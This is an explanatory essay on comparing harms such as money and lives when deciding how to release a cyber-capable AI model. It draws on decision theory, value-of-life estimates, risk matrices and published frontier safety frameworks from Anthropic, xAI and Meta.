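The last column gives expected values, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For vetted access, the expected saving is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = $2.5 billion, and the expected number of lives saved is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. For general release, the expected saving is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = $3.4 billion, but the expected number of lives saved is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, a net loss of 20 lives. Withholding has zeros because it is the baseline, which still includes harm from attacks with existing tools that continue whatever the developer does.

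A real developer would have ranges instead of single figures, and many possibilities between the two in the table. The probability of 0.7 would also be a judgement that the developer could not confirm or refute with the autumn's attack data, and a small change in it matters. At 0.6, vetted access would save an expected $2 billion and 20 lives, while general release would save $1.2 billion but lead to 60 more deaths, so vetted access would be better on both measures. At 0.7, general release would save $0.9 billion more than vetted access but lead to 45 more deaths, so the developer would have to decide how to weigh money against lives.

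## Comparing harms of different kinds

Money and lives are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. Harms can also differ in their victims, probability and reversibility. Each row of this table isolates one of these differences.

| What differs | One harm | Another harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An attack costs businesses $1 billion | An attack kills 50 people |
| Victims | 1,000 people picked at random lose $1,000 each | 1,000 people in one poor district lose $1,000 each |
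| Probability | One person is certain to die | There is a one-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die |
| Reversibility | Criminals lock a hospital's records, and staff restore them from a copy | Criminals publish the records online |

Putting a price on a life would settle only the comparison in the top row. The two harms to 1,000 people add up to the same sum of money, and both entries in the probability row have an expected value of one death, but many people would not treat the harms in either pair as equal.

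### Values without a common unit

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) distinguishes incommensurable values, which share no common unit of measurement, from incomparable options, which cannot be ranked. People can often rank things without a common unit. For example, privacy and convenience have no common unit, but publishing a million medical records is clearly worse than making patients log in twice.

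Incommensurability is still a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which converts everything to money. Chang explains that if dollars can't measure the value of a life, a government can't accurately weigh the lives a workplace safety rule saves against the price of the equipment. The government might still rank the two in some other way, unless they are incomparable, in which case no ranking exists.

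The best-known argument for incomparability comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form, which Chang named the small-improvement argument. Applied to the careers, it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
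2. A legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

If the two careers were equally good, a small pay rise in one would make it the better choice. The pay rise doesn't settle the choice, so the careers aren't equally good. Neither is better or worse than the other either, though better, worse and equal seemed to be the only possibilities. Similarly, a developer could be unable to rank general release against vetted access, and still be unable to after learning that general release would save another $1 million.

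Some philosophers reply that the careers have an exact ranking and the chooser just doesn't know it. Someone who is unsure which career is better would still be unsure if one of them paid slightly more. A developer who accepts this reply should keep gathering evidence about what is at stake and act on its best estimate in the meantime.

John Broome and others reply that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, counting his hairs more carefully won't settle whether he is bald. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. More research wouldn't help a decision-maker here, but a more precise standard would. Lawmakers set an exact age of adulthood although people mature gradually, and a regulator could set a price for a life in the same way. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but decisions would be consistent.

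Derek Parfit thought some things are only roughly equal. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a prize, and the judges can't call either the First Poet or the Novelist worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but not necessarily better than the Novelist. Parfit believed this imprecision would remain even if the judges knew all the facts and used no vague words. When comparing a poet with the Novelist, they could reasonably choose either unless one were much better. On this view, a developer needs only a rough price for a life to rule out the clearly worse options.

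Chang argues instead for a fourth relation, being "on a par". She thinks that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were too different to be exactly equal, but that they are still comparable. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If such a small difference can never make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

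Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", just as the ancient puzzle of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

If two releases are on a par, the developer may choose either. Chang adds that a chooser can create a reason to stay with one option by committing to it. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she argues that ranges of numbers cannot represent parity. On her view, a developer couldn't identify parity by valuing a life at $10 million to $30 million and checking whether the options' totals overlap.

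If all these replies fail and some options are incomparable, whether a choice between them can be justified depends on the standard used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two. If the chosen option must be at least as good as every other, no choice between incomparable options is justified. Amartya Sen requires only that it not be worse than any other, so choosing either of two incomparable options is justified.

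Freedom to choose either option can leave someone worse off when choices repeat. Someone could give up the musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then give that up for a musical career slightly worse than the original. Each move seems permissible, but together they leave the person with a worse career than the one they started with. Broome argues that people should stand by an earlier choice unless they are prepared to disown it. A developer that releases several models a year could do this by recording how it weighed lives against money the first time and explaining any later change.

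Caspar Hare raises a further puzzle about choices under uncertainty. Suppose outcomes A and B are on a par, and a coin toss decides which one happens. Under plan X, heads brings A and tails brings B, with a bonus of $1 either way. Under plan Y, heads brings B and tails brings A, with no bonus. Plan X looks better because it offers the same chances of A and B plus a dollar. But however the coin lands, X's outcome is not better than Y's, because a dollar is too little to make A better than B or B better than A. Hare recommends plan X. If he is right, a developer who compares releases one scenario at a time can miss a good reason to prefer one of them.

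### The price of a statistical life

Government agencies routinely compare lives with money, and many use the value of a statistical life. This is the amount of money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,300 in pay. The extra risk will cause one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the total they receive, $13 million.

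Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the higher pay in dangerous jobs, after adjusting for differences in skill and working conditions. They also use surveys and purchases of safety equipment. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and updates the figure for prices and incomes, so its current value is somewhat higher.

The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because few people would accept $13 million to die. The figure describes small risks spread over many people and doesn't extend to large ones. A worker who accepts $1,300 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death would probably refuse $6.5 million for a one-in-two chance.

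The evidence from wages also has weaknesses. Some workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are, and others have no safer job to go to. Poorer people accept less money for the same risk, so a separate figure for each income group would value poor people's lives less. The Department avoids this by using one national average, but a company with users all over the world has no obvious average to choose. The severity of a given dollar loss also varies by country. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere.

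One moral objection is that the workers in the example consented to the risk and were paid for it, while the victims of a cyberattack did neither. Some philosophers object to putting any price on a life. Kant distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity, and Chang describes the related view that economic gains can't make up for the loss of a life.

Supporters of the method answer that refusing to use a number leads to more deaths. With $100 million, a safety programme that saves one life for every $2 million saves 50 people, while one that needs $50 million per life saves two. This is a good reason to compare programmes, but comparing lives with lives doesn't require a price on life. Officials need a price only to decide how large the budget should be, or whether to accept more deaths for some other benefit. Even then, they don't have to believe that money fully measures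 what a life is worth. Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that money could measure every value, thought it might do well enough for practical purposes.

AI developers seldom publish a dollar value for a death, but a definition of catastrophic risk can imply one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview quotes a definition that covers large-scale harms such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death, about one and a half times the Department of Transportation's figure for 2023. By coincidence, general release and vetted access are also equally good at this value in the invented decision, where general release saves $0.9 billion more but leads to 45 more deaths.

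However, nobody wrote the definition as an exchange rate. Anthropic uses it to comply with regulations, and in its own scaling policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. California's legal definition, which CounselStack reproduces, has nearly the same numbers but counts serious injuries together with deaths, so it doesn't give a dollar value for a death alone. The numbers also changed as the bill developed, from 100 deaths or $1 billion in a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly to 50 deaths or $1 billion in a later Assembly analysis. If the definition were an exchange rate, this change would have doubled the dollar value of a death from $10 million to $20 million.

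California's two limits also apply separately, whereas an exchange rate would combine deaths and damage into one total. An attack that killed 49 people, injured nobody else and did $990 million of damage would fall below both limits. At $20 million a death, the total harm would be $1.97 billion, almost twice the financial limit.

### Ranks, bands and matrices

Another approach is to rank harms by severity without saying how far apart they are. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) does this with 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. It ranks nine groups of victims rather than the harms themselves, from artists at 1 to the general public at 9, and offers this order only as an illustration. A category of harm scores higher when more of its victims come from highly ranked groups. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms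 at 0.73, while financial and business harms scored 0.51.

Vei and colleagues calculate their score with a formula equivalent to taking the average rank, subtracting one half and dividing by the number of ranks. Averaging treats the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. They wanted to avoid this kind of assumption, and they say that their score depends only on the order of the ranks.

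Suppose harms are ranked at three levels of severity, with level 3 the most severe. The Alpha system causes level-1 harm half the time and level-3 harm the other half, while the Beta system always causes level-2 harm. Both have an average rank of 2. If the true severities of the three levels are 1, 2 and 100, Alpha's average harm is 50.5 and Beta's is 2, so Alpha is worse. If they are 1, 99 and 100, Alpha's average is still 50.5 but Beta's is 99, so Beta is worse. The average ranks are the same in both cases, so they can't show which system is worse.

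Ranks are enough to show which of two systems is less harmful when one is better at every level. If Alpha were less likely than Beta to cause harm of level 2 or above, and also less likely to cause level-3 harm, Alpha would be less harmful however far apart the levels are.

Vei and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the order of the groups. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times hardly changed the ranking of the categories, but the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 between the least and most favourable orders. The result of the small swaps is therefore reassuring only if people already roughly agree whose injuries matter most. The score also does not reflect how many incidents each category contains, because it uses only the share of them that affects each group.

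Severity bands keep some information about the size of a harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests graded scales, with bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, for harms including loss of life, property damage and economic disruption. Wide bands suit rough estimates, since experts who disagree about whether an attack would kill 20 people or 60 can still agree on the band. But the scale treats 11 deaths the same as 100 while putting 10 and 11 in different bands.

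Rating different kinds of harm on the same scale also creates a very loose exchange rate between them. If a scale gives the same rating to 11–100 deaths and to damage of $100 million–$1 billion, it treats 100 deaths as equal to $100 million, or $1 million per death, and 11 deaths as equal to $1 billion, or about $91 million per death.

A risk matrix combines bands for severity with bands for probability. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice gives "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an example entry. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that these matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. The matrix rates a hazard high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

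| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent glitch | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Occasional outage | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare breach | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The outage has more than twice the expected harm of either other hazard but gets the lowest rating. The same thing happens whenever each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Every low-rated hazard then has a larger expected harm than every medium-rated one, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix. This matters in practice because severe harms are often rarer than mild ones.

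Adding rows and columns makes such errors smaller, but they remain possible because the cells are rectangles and the lines that join equal risks are curves. Cox also showed that if a matrix meets the modest requirement that every risk with the top rating be larger than every risk with the bottom rating, no cell in the row for the lowest probabilities can have the top rating. Every cell in that row includes probabilities close to zero, and therefore risks smaller than some of those with the bottom rating. Such a matrix can't give its top rating to a disaster that experts judge very unlikely, however severe it would be, which makes it a poor tool for the AI harms that worry developers most.

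Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is, especially in comparisons across fields. Analysts who have numerical estimates do better to work with them directly than to convert them into ratings first.

### Who suffers the harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give a formal definition of how much harm an action does to one person. Let *u* be how well off the person ends up, *u′* how well off they would have been under some other action, and *d* a default level against which harm counts. If the action caused the outcome, the harm is

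max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*).

When several other actions were possible, the largest result counts. Suppose a patient's default is 80, a hospital's faulty software leaves her at 50, and better software would have left her at 100. The harm is 30 rather than 50, because missing a benefit above the default is not a harm. If the best alternative would have left her at 60, the harm would be 10.

Much of the disagreement about a release decision could be about the default. If people are entitled to the best defence that AI can offer, a developer who withholds a model harms those it would have protected, but if they are entitled only to the protection they already have, withholding it harms nobody. The formula helps show why two people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about the harm, but it doesn't settle which default is right.

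The definition can also distinguish between options with the same death toll. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A fifth of patients die under either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but whom treatment 2 would have cured, whereas treatment 2 harms 20%. A rival definition, which compares each treatment only with no treatment, gives 0% and 10%.

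Software that prevents many attacks but causes a few deaths is more like treatment 2. Anyone who shares the doctors' preference will want to know both how many deaths a release causes and how many it prevents, but the invented decision gives only the difference between them.

Adding harms across people raises the question of fairness. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority, so the policies seem very different even though the total harm is the same. A developer faces this problem if it gives a model to large companies first and attackers then target small ones instead.

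People also react differently to the certain death of one person than to a risk spread across many. Suppose one policy is sure to kill a known person in a town of 1,000, while another gives every resident a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Both policies lead to one expected death, but many people find it worse to single someone out. Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Heidari and others to replace each person's probability of harm with a weight before summing across people, as psychologists do when they model how people perceive risk.

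The weights can raise or lower a policy's score. If people treat a chance of one in 1,000 as though it were one in 100, the lottery policy scores 10 and looks far worse than killing the known person, which scores 1. If they ignore such a small chance, the lottery policy scores 0 and looks harmless. Psychologists have observed both reactions. The weights may help predict which policies people will support, but that is a weak reason to think those policies are better. A developer could instead publish the expected total next to a breakdown of who bears the risk, so readers can see how fairness affected the choice.

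### Rare disasters and lasting losses

A one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death, but there are good reasons to worry about it more. Hospitals that can treat 50 casualties may be overwhelmed by 5,000, so people die who would otherwise have survived. An attack that disables a whole country's power grid also hampers the engineers who would repair it. An analyst should include these additional harms in the estimate. Once they are included, giving each death in a large disaster extra weight requires a further reason, such as a belief that losing a whole community is worse than losing the same number of people in different places.

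Adding weight for permanence can lead to the same double counting. People know that death is irreversible when they demand higher pay for dangerous work, so the value of a statistical life already partly reflects it. By contrast, nobody can make stolen medical records secret again once they are published, and a price based on the cost of repairing the computers would leave that loss out.

Something irreplaceable can still be compared with other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin argues that people often mistake irreplaceability for incomparability. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, a developer may be right to accept a loss that no gain can replace and still have reason to regret it.

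An estimate of a decision's harm should also account for whether the developer can reverse the decision, because that affects how long the harm lasts. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing $400 million of harm a month. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected harm is $40 million. If it has published the weights and the harm continues for a year, the expected harm is $480 million.

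### Rights and absolute priorities

A company could catch more criminals by having its staff read every private conversation with its chatbot. Many people would object even if this prevented a lot of harm, because they see privacy as a right and not as something to weigh against other benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms to human rights are hard to estimate clearly, even with rough categories, and some philosophers would say that estimating them is the wrong approach.

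One alternative is lexical priority, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word that begins with A comes before every word that begins with B. Chang also describes a weaker version that applies only above some threshold. A minor breach of privacy could then be worth accepting for a large enough benefit, but a serious one could not. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar position on AI. It calls intolerable risks "absolute" and finds no benefit that could justify them, but lets regulators weigh lesser risks against benefits.

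Lexical priority can let tiny probabilities determine the choice when harms are uncertain, though it seems attractive when they are certain. If saving lives outranks any amount of money, a safeguard that cuts the chance of one death by one in a trillion is worth $1 billion, or any other sum. Money would matter only when two options had exactly the same expected number of deaths, which almost never happens. In the invented decision, the rule favors vetted access, which looks sensible, but it would still do so if vetted access saved an expected billionth of a life and cost the whole economy.

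Nobody lives by such a rule. Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but sometimes stops for a good meal. A reasonable life balances several values, so the doctor hasn't made a mistake about the value of life.

An obvious repair, ignoring very small probabilities such as those below one in a million, gives results that depend on how people divide up their decisions. If a chatbot answers a billion requests, and each answer has a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to a death, every answer falls below the limit, but the expected toll is 100 deaths. Such a limit makes sense only when applied to the whole release, or to everything a developer does in a year. Even then, many developers could together exceed the limit while each stays below it.

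It may be better to apply the priority to actions instead of outcomes. If a rule forbids the company's staff to read private conversations without consent, they can obey it without calculating probabilities. Such a rule is less useful when every option puts the same right at risk. If reading some conversations would stop thieves from publishing all of them, both reading them and not reading them threaten privacy. The company could still refuse to read them on principle, but it would have to accept that more people's secrets may come out.

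### Attacks and malfunctions

Suppose a software fault shuts down one hospital and a hacker shuts down another, and one patient dies in each. The harm to each patient is the same, and the formula that Beckers and colleagues propose has no term for anyone's intentions. Yet people often fear and resent the attack more, and a developer has to decide whether to count that reaction when weighing the two harms.

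Some of the difference between an attack and a malfunction comes from the further harm that follows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year. An attack can also encourage imitators, and a hacker who succeeds at one hospital may try another. A malfunction can spread too, if thousands of hospitals run the same software, but nobody is directing it at new targets. An analyst can count all of this as expected harm without deciding that a death by attack is worse in itself.

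Harms also differ in who is to blame for them. A hacker shares the blame for an attack, whereas a malfunction may be entirely the developer's fault. This suggests that developers should take more care over malfunctions, while public fear suggests the opposite. The argument from blame is weaker when the developer could easily have foreseen the misuse. Blame is also a poor measure of how much protection people need, just as ambulances don't prioritize victims by how severely a court would punish whoever harmed them.

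Suppose a developer can spend $10 million either on preventing three expected deaths from malfunctions or on preventing two from attacks. If those figures already include all further effects, choosing the second option because attacks get extra weight means accepting one more expected death, which would be hard to justify to the families. But estimates for attacks rarely include every further effect, since attackers adapt to what the developer does. If preventing two deaths this year would also discourage attacks that would kill two more people next year, preventing attacks would save four lives instead of three.

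## Adding up costs and benefits

Once people have decided how much each kind of harm counts, they can add up the costs and benefits of each option and choose the one with the best total. These methods are called compensatory because a large enough gain in one area makes up for a loss in another. Ziosi and colleagues describe several compensatory methods that risk managers use in other industries, and note that their suitability for the most advanced AI systems is largely untested.

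### A price on everything

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money. If money and lives are the only things at stake, the net benefit of an option is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

probability × (M + v × L),

where M is the money the option saves in that outcome, L is the number of lives it saves, and v is the dollar value of a life. Losses count as negative savings. The rule is to choose the option with the largest net benefit.

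In the invented release decision, vetted access would be expected to save $2.5 billion and 25 lives, while general release would be expected to save $3.4 billion but lose 20 lives. The table shows the net benefits, in billions of dollars, for four values of v.

| Option | v = $0 | v = $13.2 million | v = $20 million | v = $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 2.50 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
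| General release | 3.40 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

General release saves $0.9 billion more than vetted access but leads to 45 more deaths, so it has the larger net benefit only if a death is valued at less than $0.9 billion / 45 = $20 million. At $13.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2023, its net benefit is larger by about $0.3 billion. The break-even value is often more useful than the totals. Someone who values a life at $5 million and someone who values it at $15 million will disagree about the size of every benefit in the table, but they will make the same choice because both values are below $20 million.

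There is also a break-even value for p, the probability that defenders adopt the model faster. If only money counts, general release is worth 10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12 billion dollars, and vetted access is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 billion. General release is therefore better only if p exceeds 11/17, or about 0.65. Counting each death at $13.2 million raises the break-even probability to 0.69, and counting only lives raises it to 0.83.

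The developer estimates p at 0.7, barely above the 0.69 threshold for preferring general release to vetted access. At 0.68, vetted access would be the better choice, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points. Vetted access is better than withholding the model, in both money and lives, whenever p exceeds 0.2. The analysis therefore gives a strong reason not to withhold the model, but hardly any reason to prefer general release to vetted access.

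Analysts can also work out what it would be worth to learn more before deciding. They draw a decision tree, which sets out the choices and chance events in order. Suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether defenders or attackers would adopt the model faster. The developer would release it generally in the first case and withhold it in the second. With lives at $13.2 million, the expected net benefit would be 0.7 × $11.3 billion, or $7.9 billion, which is $4.8 billion more than the best choice without the test. No real test is perfect, so $4.8 billion is an upper limit on the value of testing, but even a rough trial could be worth a costly delay.

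The table ignores timing. Analysts usually discount later effects. At 3% a year, $1 billion saved in ten years counts as $744 million today, and at 7% it counts as $508 million. If attackers use a new model immediately and defenders take years to fix the flaws it finds, the harms come before the benefits, so a higher discount rate makes general release look worse. Analysts disagree about whether to discount lives in the same way as money.

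The result also depends on which options the analyst considers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as though the risks were fixed, because developers' choices affect how large they are. This is a good objection to analyses that consider only a few options, but cost-benefit analysis can compare any number. Suppose that adding better monitoring to general release would cut losses by a quarter in the case where attackers adopt the model faster. General release would then be expected to save $4.3 billion and 2.5 lives, and it would beat vetted access unless each death were valued at more than $80 million. In this example, a modest improvement in safeguards would affect the choice more than most disagreements about the value of a life.

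### Weights instead of prices

Multi-criteria decision analysis seems to avoid putting a price on life. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, commonly from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. The method can handle criteria with no natural unit, such as public trust, if people can agree on scores.

Suppose the developer gives money a weight of 0.6 and lives a weight of 0.4.

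| Option | Score for money | Score for lives | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 44 | 18 |
| Vetted access | 74 | 100 | 84 |
| General release | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Vetted access scores 74 for money because its saving is 74% of the largest one. Withholding scores 44 for lives because saving nobody is 44% of the way from losing 20 lives to saving 25. Overall, vetted access ranks well ahead of the other options and withholding ranks well behind them.

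The developer might now drop withholding, since it has no chance of winning, and rescale the scores. Vetted access is the worse of the two remaining options on money and the better on lives, so it scores 0 on money and 100 on lives, while general release scores 100 and 0. With the same weights, the totals are 40 for vetted access and 60 for general release. The order has reversed although neither option has changed, which decision analysts call rank reversal.

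This happens because the meaning of a weight depends on the range of outcomes it covers. With three options, the 60 points for money cover a range of $3.4 billion, or about 18 points per billion. The 40 points for lives cover a range of 45 lives, or about 0.9 points each, so a life counts for as much as $50 million. With two options, the 60 points for money cover only $0.9 billion, so each billion is worth 67 points and a life is worth $13 million. The break-even value of $20 million lies between these two values of a life. The method therefore does put a price on life, and dropping an option cut that price by almost three quarters.

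Swing weighting fixes this because the analyst asks about the ranges directly. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is the worst on every criterion and asks which criterion the developer would most like to move from worst to best. Suppose the developer would rather go from saving nothing to saving $3.4 billion than from losing 20 lives to saving 25. The analyst gives the change in money 100 points and asks how many points the other change is worth. If the answer is 67, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, as before.

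Without the withholding option, the range for money shrinks to $0.9 billion. If every billion matters equally, that smaller change is worth 26 points, while the change in lives is still worth 67. The new weights are 0.28 for money and 0.72 for lives, and vetted access wins by 72 to 28. An analyst could also avoid the reversal by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at $0 and $10 billion, and keeping them fixed when people add or remove options.

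Weights based only on the question "How important is money compared with lives?" look reasonable but mean very little. They also leave the method open to manipulation, because anyone who controls the list of options can change the winner without changing the weights. Swing weighting doesn't prevent double counting when criteria overlap. If the developer adds "hospitals kept open" as a third criterion, for example, the developer may count some of the same lives twice.

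### Removing a risk somewhere else

Safety engineers sometimes let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another without calculating an overall total. Ziosi and colleagues describe a rule called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if other risks have fallen by at least as much. European transport regulators use a related principle, GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the best existing ones.

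Treating two risks as equivalent is easiest to defend when they are of the same kind and fall on the same people. If a developer loosens a filter but adds monitoring that prevents as many intrusions as the change allows, its customers are no worse off overall.

It is harder to apply when the reduction has little to do with the product. General release leads to 45 more deaths than vetted access. The developer could offset those deaths by spending $90 million on a health programme that saves one life for every $2 million. General release and the programme together would save 25 lives, the same as vetted access, and $3.31 billion, which is $0.81 billion more.

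But the developer could also pay for the programme under vetted access, which would save $2.41 billion and 70 lives. The difference between the two kinds of release would again be $0.9 billion and 45 lives. The programme therefore counts in favour of general release only if it depends on that choice, for instance if a regulator makes it a condition of approval. If the developer would have paid for the programme anyway, it belongs in the baseline.

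The two packages also have the same net effect on lives only on average. If attackers adopt the model faster, general release leads to 300 deaths and the programme prevents 45, for a net loss of 255 lives, compared with ten under vetted access. Anyone especially worried about large disasters has good reason to reject the exchange.

Treating different kinds of risk as equivalent also requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Ziosi and colleagues give examples ranging from financial losses and physical injuries to lost public trust and violations of rights, and note that developers' safety frameworks often omit the method for combining them or leave it implicit. They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If so, reducing other risks cannot make up for it, and the developer needs to set a limit on that risk rather than add it to the others.

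### Benefits in company frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and some of these mention benefits. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), many frameworks anticipate capabilities or outcomes that could shift the balance from defenders towards attackers.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) allowed that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks a particular test had identified. In its example, a model has a high risk of some kinds of malicious cyber use, but releasing it to certain trusted parties might be beneficial "if it would empower defenders more than attackers", or if it would otherwise reduce the number of catastrophic events.

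This rule is compensatory but loose. Suppose a model helps defenders stop 100 attacks that would have cost $1 million each, and helps attackers carry out two that cost $100 million each. The model has helped stop more attacks than it has helped carry out, yet total losses have risen by $100 million. Counting catastrophic events has a similar weakness, because it treats an attack that kills 60 people the same as one that kills 6,000.

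xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer includes the clause. The company now proceeds only if it judges each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. Some of the framework's terms come from the European Union's Code of Practice, which may explain the change. xAI can still limit a model's full abilities to trusted parties, but as a way of reducing risk. The same release might therefore pass under the old version because defenders gain more than attackers, and under the new one because few attackers get access.

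Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, has a section on benefits. Meta considers them hard to measure because they develop over different periods from the risks, and because it is difficult to put a value on benefits such as faster scientific research. It still intends to take them into account, partly so that it chooses safeguards that don't eliminate them.

However, benefits cannot make up for a catastrophic risk under Meta's rules. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, the company must first reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". If general release in the invented decision failed that test, Meta would rule it out before comparing $3.4 billion with $2.5 billion. Meta also promises to study how models with strong cyber abilities affect attackers relative to defenders, taking account of their motivation, funding and skill. It will consider giving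 defenders access that others don't have. Such a study could supply some of the numbers for a cost-benefit analysis.

Anthropic came closest to stating a cost-benefit test. In the introduction to version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), the company describes how it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. It has since revised the policy three times, most recently in July (Anthropic, 2026).

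Taken literally, the April test would rule out a release that was profitable for the company but harmful overall. But it would not settle the invented decision, because if each life is valued at $13.2 million, vetted access and general release both have benefits well above their costs, so both pass. To choose between them, the company would have to work out which has the larger net benefit, and to do that it would have to decide what value to put on a life.

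### What the totals leave out

Ziosi and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and that it handles effects on public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. A harm without a number often counts as zero. Suppose general release would also expose the private messages of five million people if attackers adopted the model faster. If the analyst had no price for privacy, the leak would not affect the result. Benefits can be left out in the same way, such as the scientific research that Meta finds hard to value.

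A break-even calculation shows how large the omitted harm would have to be to reverse the result. With each life valued at $13.2 million, general release is ahead of vetted access by $306 million. The leak has a 30% chance of happening, so vetted access would come out ahead if the leak did more than $1.02 billion of harm, or about $204 per person. People can judge whether having their messages published is worse than losing $204 without putting an exact dollar value on privacy. The calculation works less well for a harm such as lost public trust, because people may have no idea whether the right figure is $10 million or $10 billion.

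Another objection is that those who gain are often not those who lose. In the 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Under general release, businesses could save billions of dollars while hospital patients die in attacks, and the total benefits could exceed the total costs even if the patients' families receive nothing. The businesses could pay the families, but no payment could compensate the patients who died.

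The objection is weaker when everyone shares the gains and risks. If a release gave everyone the same chance of benefiting and the same chance of being harmed, and the benefits were large enough, most people might reasonably accept it in advance. The objection is much stronger when attackers concentrate on small hospitals and most of the savings go to large companies.

Analysts can give extra weight to losses among people who are already badly off. If a release saves large companies $120 million and costs small clinics $100 million, it has a net benefit of $20 million. If every dollar the clinics lose counts as $1.50, it has a net loss of $30 million. Choosing these weights is another judgement that someone has to defend, but so is leaving them out, because that assumes a dollar matters equally to everyone.

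### Unstated weights

Some people refuse to put weights on lives, money or privacy. The usual reply is that their choices imply weights even if they never state them. In the invented decision, a developer who accepts the figures and chooses general release is acting as though a life were worth no more than $20 million, while one who chooses vetted access is acting as though it were worth at least that much.

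Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, make a similar argument about limits on risk. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The researchers point out that a company without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly examine it. When a company publishes its limit, outsiders can also easily see if the company later weakens it.

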